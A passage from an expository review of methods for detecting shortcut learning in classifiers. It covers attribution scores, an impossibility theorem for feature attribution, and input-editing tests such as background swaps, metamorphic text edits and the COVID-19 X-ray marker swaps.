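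| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradient but reduce it to one score per word differently: one takes its mean and the other its length. A word whose gradient is (3, −3) has a mean of zero but a length of about 4.2. On BERT, this choice determines whether the method finds nearly every planted word or misses more than half of them. Gradient times input, which Feng and colleagues used for input reduction, does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT.

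The choice of blank input, or baseline, for integrated gradients mattered as much. With an all-zero baseline, the method found a single planted word in BERT in 29 per cent of the short reviews and 59 per cent of the long ones. With a baseline made of BERT's mask token, it found the word in 71 and 99 per cent. An integrated gradients result therefore means little unless the reader knows which settings produced it.

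This protocol is closer to discovering an unknown shortcut than K-SSD is, because a developer who knows nothing about the shortcut would also start with the top-ranked words. But a developer who sees a made-up word like "#0" ranked first in one review after another will become suspicious, whereas "not" or "never" would look normal. A list of top words also doesn't show that their order matters. And Bastings and colleagues score only the models that learned the shortcut, so a method that highlights any unusual word, whether or not the model uses it, could do well.

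*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) works with natural cues instead, and finds and confirms them in separate stages. A language model examines unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and *UNMASK* measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in the associated label.

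On MultiNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets with telltale hypotheses, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the classifier relied on none. The correlations in the data would not have revealed these differences. The patterns included familiar ones such as negation and word overlap between the two sentences, which is reassuring. But natural cues have no full list to compare against, so the number of missed shortcuts remains unknown.

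### Laughter behind the applause

Several newer methods try to discover a cue by identifying what many explanations have in common. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each picture into meaningful segments and averages the attribution scores within each. It reports finding planted shortcuts even when they appeared in only a few pictures. Such a method depends on the segmentation. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation algorithms of an earlier method, ACE, and found that they isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the images and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

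*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates the description as well. The method divides a recording into 0.1-second pieces, silences different combinations, and estimates how much each piece matters to the classifier. It keeps the most important 10% of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound. From each model's descriptions of 30 recordings per class, a language model extracts up to five recurring concepts. A concept counts only if it is found for at least three of the six audio-language models.

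The method was tested on five target sounds. In one version of the training data, every recording of the target contained a particular companion sound, such as laughter with applause, and in the clean version none did. A shortcut counted as learned if the classifier did significantly better on test recordings with the companion than on those without it. Recall here is the average of the shares of target and non-target recordings that the classifier got right.

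| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

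The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The method clearly identified three and labelled the wind only as "continuous sound", although someone listening to the recordings could probably tell it was wind. The dog classifier had not learned to rely on the clock, and the method didn't report a clock. It also didn't report the companion sound for any of the five classifiers trained on clean data.

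This counts as discovery because nobody specified which sounds the method should look for. The absence of false alarms is less impressive, because the recordings used to explain the clean classifiers apparently contained no companion sounds, such as laughter. Only the dog-and-clock pair tested whether the method would avoid naming a companion sound that was present but unused. A better test would apply the method to the clean applause classifier using recordings that contain laughter.

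For the clean applause classifier, the method returned "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise", and an auditor who didn't know the planted cue would have to investigate all three. Bolaños and colleagues think the explosion was misheard applause and the beep was music cut short, since 15 of the 30 recordings had labels related to music. Crowd noise might be a real shortcut that they hadn't planted. The test is also small, with five pairs, and they chose one of twelve settings for the detailed analysis.

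### When the test image lacks the cue

Some mistakes happen because a cue is missing. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures. The test pictures had no square, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one such picture, so a user might conclude that the network had used the right part of the picture but failed to recognise this sheep. The map can't show the red square because the square isn't in the picture. At best, a map could highlight the empty corner, and the user would have to guess which cue was missing.

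The square is in the training pictures, so Bacha and George trace the prediction back to them. For a training example and a test example, they calculate the gradient of the loss ℒ with respect to the network's weights θ. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures the influence:

*S* = cos(∇_θ ℒ(test), ∇_θ ℒ(train)).

A small training step that reduces the loss on the training example should also reduce the loss on the test example if *S* is positive, and increase it if *S* is negative. *S* alone only ranks whole pictures. To find the relevant part of a training picture, the researchers calculate how *S* changes with each of its pixels, which gives a heatmap of the training picture instead of the test picture.

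For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. The user needs a mistake to start from but doesn't need to suspect anything beforehand. However, this is one example, and a red square is easy to recognise once highlighted.

In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George varied the share of dog training pictures with a coloured patch from none to all. As the patch became more common, the network misclassified more ships that carried the same patch, and a larger share of the brightest pixels in the heatmaps fell on the patch. This kind of test can confirm a known shortcut, because Bacha and George had to know about the patch to put it on the ships.

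They also tested the heatmaps without any planted cue. They kept the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the pixels in an influential training picture, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent of the pixels instead. The method therefore finds pixels that matter for what the network learns from a picture, at least over a single step. It requires the training pictures, which an engineer who receives only a finished model may not have.

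## Checking a suspected cue by changing the input

Attribution scores can suggest which cue a model relies on. To test this, a researcher can change that cue in the input and run the model again. The test would be necessary even if attribution maps had no noise and everyone agreed on the settings. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved that the scores from popular methods can be no better than guessing for some questions about a model.

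### Same score, different behaviour

The theorem, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline (or from the average over several baselines). It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

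The user wants to know how the model behaves near a particular input, such as whether a small change to one feature would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to finding spurious features and to recourse, which means working out, for example, what a rejected loan applicant would have to change to get the loan.

If a model has only one feature, *x*, integrated gradients attributes the whole difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline to *x*. The table compares four such models, each with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1.

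| Output as *x* goes from 0 to 1 | Score at *x* = 1 | Change in output if *x* falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at *x* = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Rises to 1 at *x* = 0.5, then returns to 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat model has the highest score even though small changes in *x* don't affect its output, while the model that returns to 0 has a score of 0 and responds strongly to small changes. If *x* is the brightness of a hospital tag, a bright tag gets a score of 0 in the second model, yet the output would rise to its maximum at a hospital whose tags are half as bright.

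Suppose a user wants a rule that turns the score into an answer to the question "Does the output respond to small changes?" The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the model does respond, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the model doesn't. A score of 1 can come from the flat model or the steadily rising one, so the rule has to treat them alike. If it answers yes with probability *p*, its sensitivity on the rising model is *p* and its specificity on the flat one is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, and a user who ignored the score and answered yes with the same probability would do just as well. In general, for any rule that uses only the scores,

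sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where both are the worst values over the models that the user considers possible.

This argument requires that the possible models include some with the same scores but different behavior near the input. Models made of a few straight pieces meet this condition, as the table shows, and neural networks easily do too. The argument extends to large networks because integrated-gradients scores are linear in the model. If the function that rises to 1 and returns to 0 is added to a network's output, every score stays the same, because the function is 0 at both the baseline and the input. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, however, they could find its exact slope by dividing the score by the distance from the baseline.

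### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers the worst case and does not show how often scores mislead people about trained networks. In the experiments with planted words, several attribution methods almost always ranked those words at the top. A high score can therefore be a good reason to investigate a feature, even though it does not guarantee anything about how the model responds to that feature.

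The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It gives the correct slope for both models, 0 for the flat one and −2 for the one that returns to 0, but it misses the effect of larger changes where the output has levelled off.

When there is only one feature, a complete score equals the effect of replacing the input with the baseline, but when several features interact, a feature's score may differ from the effect of removing it alone. For the cow classifier that uses both the object and the grass, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.49, but removing either one alone lowers the classifier's confidence by only 0.12.

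The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the user has defined the question, running the model repeatedly can do better than many complex attribution methods. Suppose the user knows that the output never changes by more than 2 for each unit of *x*, which is true of all four models in the table. If they run the model at 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, every value in that range is within 0.025 of a tested one, so they know the output across the range to within 0.05.

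However, the same grid takes 441 runs for two features and more than four million for five. Direct queries are therefore most useful once the user has a short list of suspected features. Attribution scores are one way to get that list.

### Four ways to edit an input

A researcher who suspects a cue can remove it, add it to an input from another class, swap it between two inputs, or keep it and change the core feature. These edits can give different results for the same model. The table shows the confidence in "cow" for the two classifiers used so far and a third that needs both the cow and the grass. The third classifier's confidence is the logistic function of (−8 + 6*o* + 6*b*), where *o* is the object and *b* is the background.

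| Picture | Either is enough | Ignores grass | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, unedited | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| Same picture, grass removed | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 0.12 |
| Same picture, cow removed | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Boat on water, unedited | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Boat, with grass added | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Removing the cue tests whether it is necessary. The classifier that accepts either feature still outputs "cow" without the grass, so a researcher who counts only changed labels would conclude that the grass doesn't matter. Adding grass to the boat picture tests whether the cue is sufficient, and it makes this classifier output "cow". The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues also tests sufficiency. It would miss the third classifier, which never outputs "cow" because of grass alone but mislabels every cow on a beach.

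Swapping the backgrounds of the two pictures combines both tests. The first classifier then labels both pictures "cow", the second labels both correctly, and the third labels neither "cow".

In this toy example, erasing the cow gives the same result as adding grass to the boat picture. In a real photograph, though, erasing a cow from a field leaves the lighting, camera height and fences that tend to accompany cows. If the model still answers "cow", something in the rest of the picture is enough to produce that answer, but the researcher doesn't yet know what. Erasing the cow can therefore reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, while adding grass tests only the grass. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises similarly changed the correct answer but kept everything in the hypothesis that might indicate the old one.

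*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) applies such edits to objects that often appear together. For example, a model might recognise tennis rackets partly by the people holding them. The paper's method, SPIRE, sorts photographs by whether they contain the main object, the suspected cue, both or neither. It then moves photographs between these groups by adding or removing the object or the cue. Removing the racket from a photograph of a player leaves only the cue, the person.

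### Swapping the backgrounds of photographs

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested thousands of photographs in this way. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, to create ImageNet-9. They used an algorithm to cut out the objects, then pasted them onto other backgrounds. To make background-only pictures, they covered the object with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the picture. They avoided neural inpainting because it might fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

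The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training pictures. Random guessing would give 11.1 per cent.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on a larger set with the same classes | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 73.8 | 89.9 | 71.3 |
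| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| Background only | 40.5 | 43.6 | 14.6 |

The network trained on ImageNet-9 is 32.4 percentage points less accurate on pictures with random backgrounds than on unedited ones. Accuracy drops by 12.2 points even when the new background comes from the same class, perhaps because of rough edges around the pasted objects. Xiao and colleagues therefore count only the remaining 20.2 points as the effect of misleading backgrounds, and call this the background gap.

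This control is sensible but may remove too much. The birds come from 52 narrower ImageNet classes, so a background "from the same class" might put a woodland bird over open sea. So some of the 12.2 points could also reflect reliance on the background.

The gap was 14.3 points for the network trained on the larger set and 6.0 for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more data explained much of this difference. Training on random backgrounds eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy on unedited pictures by almost 13 points compared with ordinary training, so the backgrounds had contained useful information.

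They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. This is a good measure of the network's vulnerability to deliberately chosen backgrounds, but not of its ordinary error rate. With randomly chosen backgrounds, the network trained on the larger set was wrong only 24.4 per cent of the time.

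They also estimate that networks need the background for about 35 per cent of the pictures, which is probably too high. The estimate includes every picture that a network classified correctly before the edit and incorrectly on a random background. Some of those mistakes must come from the cutting and pasting, which the background gap controls for but this estimate does not.

More recent work varies how unsuitable the background is. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced the objects in 1,137 ImageNet photographs with other objects. They measured how closely two classes were related by comparing the lists of weights that a classifier's last layer holds for each class. They subtracted the cosine of the angle between the two lists from 1 and combined the results from ten classifiers. By this measure, the television might be close to some household objects and far from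 most birds.

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. Accuracy fell in all of them as the object and background became less related, with a drop of 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant ones. Every picture in this comparison had an object pasted onto a background, so the pasting alone can't explain the trend. The trend also persisted when they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges.

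The trend did not hold for every background. In indoor scenes and other human surroundings, accuracy more often rose as the object became less related. The curve also changed when relatedness was measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts. The trend therefore applies to classes that classifiers treat as similar, which a person would not always group together.

A network may give a wrong answer on a strange background even when it has detected the object. Bersch and colleagues examined the patches of one vision transformer and found cases in which many patches pointed to the correct class although the final prediction was wrong. A simple procedure that took these patches into account raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. But in most of the additional errors at larger distances, few patches pointed to the object.

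### Using attribution scores to choose the edit

With text, a researcher can use attribution scores to choose which word to change. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested how much this helps. Metamorphic testing checks whether a program gives consistent answers to related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to each one. For example, if an edit leaves the meaning of a film review unchanged, a sentiment classifier should give the review the same label as before.

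They tested four small classifiers, based on DistilBERT, BART and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, on film reviews, news topics and reports from the software platform GitHub. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score each word by masking it, and choose the word with the highest score.
2. Ask a language model to remove this word or replace it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". In another version, the language model inserts a misleading word instead.
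3. Discard the edited text if another model finds that the two versions do not imply each other, or if the edit makes the text much less natural. The second check uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text.

The table shows failure rates, meaning the percentage of edited texts that changed the prediction, averaged over the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. The columns headed "valid" count only failures that passed both checks.

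| Edit | Guided choice, all | Guided choice, valid | Random choice, all | Random choice, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply delete the word | 7.4 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Language model removes or weakens it | 7.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Language model inserts a misleading word | 9.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 2.7 |

The checks changed the results most for deletion. When Chen and Besenk deleted the highest-scoring word from film reviews, DistilBERT changed its prediction in 17.57 per cent of cases, but only 1.71 per cent were valid failures. Most of the original failures came from edits that had damaged the text or changed its meaning, so counting them all would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on single words.

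Chen and Besenk report that explanation-guided testing produced 2.30 times as many valid failures as simpler methods. Most of this advantage comes from the language model's rewriting. When the language model did the editing in both cases, using attribution scores to choose the word raised the rate of valid failures from 3.91 to 4.63 per cent, a real but modest improvement. The scores made no reliable difference for inserted words. They seem to have been useful here but not essential.

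The checks are not strict. An edit passes the meaning check if a model assigns a probability above 0.08 both to the original sentence implying the edited one and to the reverse. One example changes a sentence praising a fresh perspective to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." This edit scored 0.65 and passed, although a classifier that now labels the sentence negative is arguably right. People judged that 94.7 per cent of the edits that passed this check had kept their label. The published counts give that figure only if the headings for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected edits are swapped, and as printed they give 73 per cent.

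The valid failures include some plausible shortcuts. One news classifier changed its answer about a headline on European shares when the edit removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency. Removing the word "bug" from a GitHub report made BART misclassify it even though the report still contained an error message. The agency's name is the clearer shortcut, since "bug" is reasonable evidence of a bug report. Both edits show that the removed word was necessary for the original answer in that text. Testing whether "(AFP)" is also sufficient would require adding it to headlines about other subjects.

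### From suspicion to confirmation in COVID-19 X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built thousands of models to detect the disease in X-rays and other scans. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether such models had learned to recognise the disease. They were suspicious because all the positive X-rays often came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so a model could get every answer right just by recognising the collection.

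The published studies usually gave instructions for building a model rather than the model itself, so DeGrave and colleagues built a representative model and hundreds of variations to cover the differences that might arise in training.

They first tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked, the models did well on held-out X-rays from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on the outside X-rays. This was strong evidence that something was wrong, but it didn't identify the cause, because new hospitals may also have different equipment or patients at a different stage of the disease. Accuracy dropped similarly when they trained on a second collection from a single region, which they had expected to be less prone to the problem.

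Attribution maps then pointed to some suspected cues. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted the corners of the images, the diaphragm and the markers radiographers use to label left and right. Some maps highlighted mainly the lungs and looked quite reasonable. Janizek warned that a model may seem to behave well if one looks at only a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

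To test what the maps suggested, the team trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the original models typically misclassified the altered images. The generative networks must therefore have changed something the models used. But a generated X-ray can differ from the original in many ways, including in the lungs, so this test couldn't show which difference mattered.

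In a simpler edit, the researchers took pairs of X-rays, one positive and one negative, and swapped their text markers by hand. The models' performance depended on the markers, which have nothing to do with the disease. Unlike the maps, this test changed the suspected cue while leaving the lungs as they were. It doesn't show how much of the drop in performance at other hospitals came from the markers, since the models may also have used the corners and the patient's position.

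Other cues in these collections would never appear as a bright spot on an attribution map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectors", networks that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative X-rays. In COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, the two groups differed in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences. These detectors test the data, so checking whether a particular model uses sharpness would require blurring or sharpening some X-rays and running the model on them.

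### When an edit changes more than the cue

The marker swap is convincing partly because markers are small and separate from the anatomy. Other cues are harder to isolate. SPIRE removes an object by filling the box around it with grey, so removing a tennis player may also remove part of the racket. Like any other mask, the grey box can itself affect the prediction. Removing all the colour from a photograph, as SimpleBits' developers did twice, can change both the object and its surroundings.

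Generative models can make more realistic edits, but they may reproduce the correlation the researcher wants to break. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove a pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung) from X-rays while keeping the chest drain used to treat it. Because the two usually appear together, an image generator prompted to remove the disease may also remove the drain. If the classifier then labeled the edited X-ray "healthy", nobody could tell whether that prediction was due to the missing disease or the missing drain.

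The solution uses two masks with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many steps. The edit mask marks the area that should change, and the keep mask marks the area that must not. At every step, the text prompt affects only the area inside the edit mask. The model can adjust the surroundings so that the edit leaves no visible border, and the procedure then restores the original content inside the keep mask.

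Some tests change the core feature and keep the suspected cue. One classifier still reported a pneumothorax after an edit removed the pneumothorax from the X-ray but left the drain in place. Another, trained on COVID-19 cases and healthy patients from different hospitals, still reported COVID-19 after an edit removed the signs of the disease but left the hospital's markers. Such tests are especially useful in medicine, where real X-rays of a treated lung with the drain still in place may be rare.

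The masks help only if the cue and the disease are in different places, as Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge. For example, masks can't separate a tumour from the colour cast of the same tissue. The diffusion model may also smooth away a scanner's grain outside the keep mask, which would hide a shortcut based on that grain. If the edit leaves faint traces of disease, a classifier that still predicts the disease may be correct. A radiologist could check the edited images for these traces. A researcher could also run the same procedure with a prompt that leaves the disease in place. If the prediction changes anyway, the editing itself is at least partly responsible. Editing had a similar effect on ImageNet-9, where pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class lowered accuracy.

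Sometimes an edit misleads because it changes too little. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the correct answer but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Many attribution methods, including integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, give these variables nonzero scores.

Suppose a disease brightens a patch of lung by 2 units, and the film's exposure brightens the whole picture by an amount unrelated to the disease. A sensible model subtracts the brightness of an empty strip at the edge from that of the patch and reports disease if the difference is above 1. On a healthy film that exposure brightens by 3 units, the model calculates 3 − 3 = 0. If a researcher blackens the strip, the difference becomes 3 − 0 = 3 and the model reports disease.

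The model uses the strip only to correct for exposure, although the strip looks like a shortcut because it has a high score and the edit changes the prediction. On real films the strip and the patch brighten together, so a fairer edit would raise the exposure of the whole film from 3 to 4. The model would then calculate 4 − 4 = 0 and still predict "healthy".
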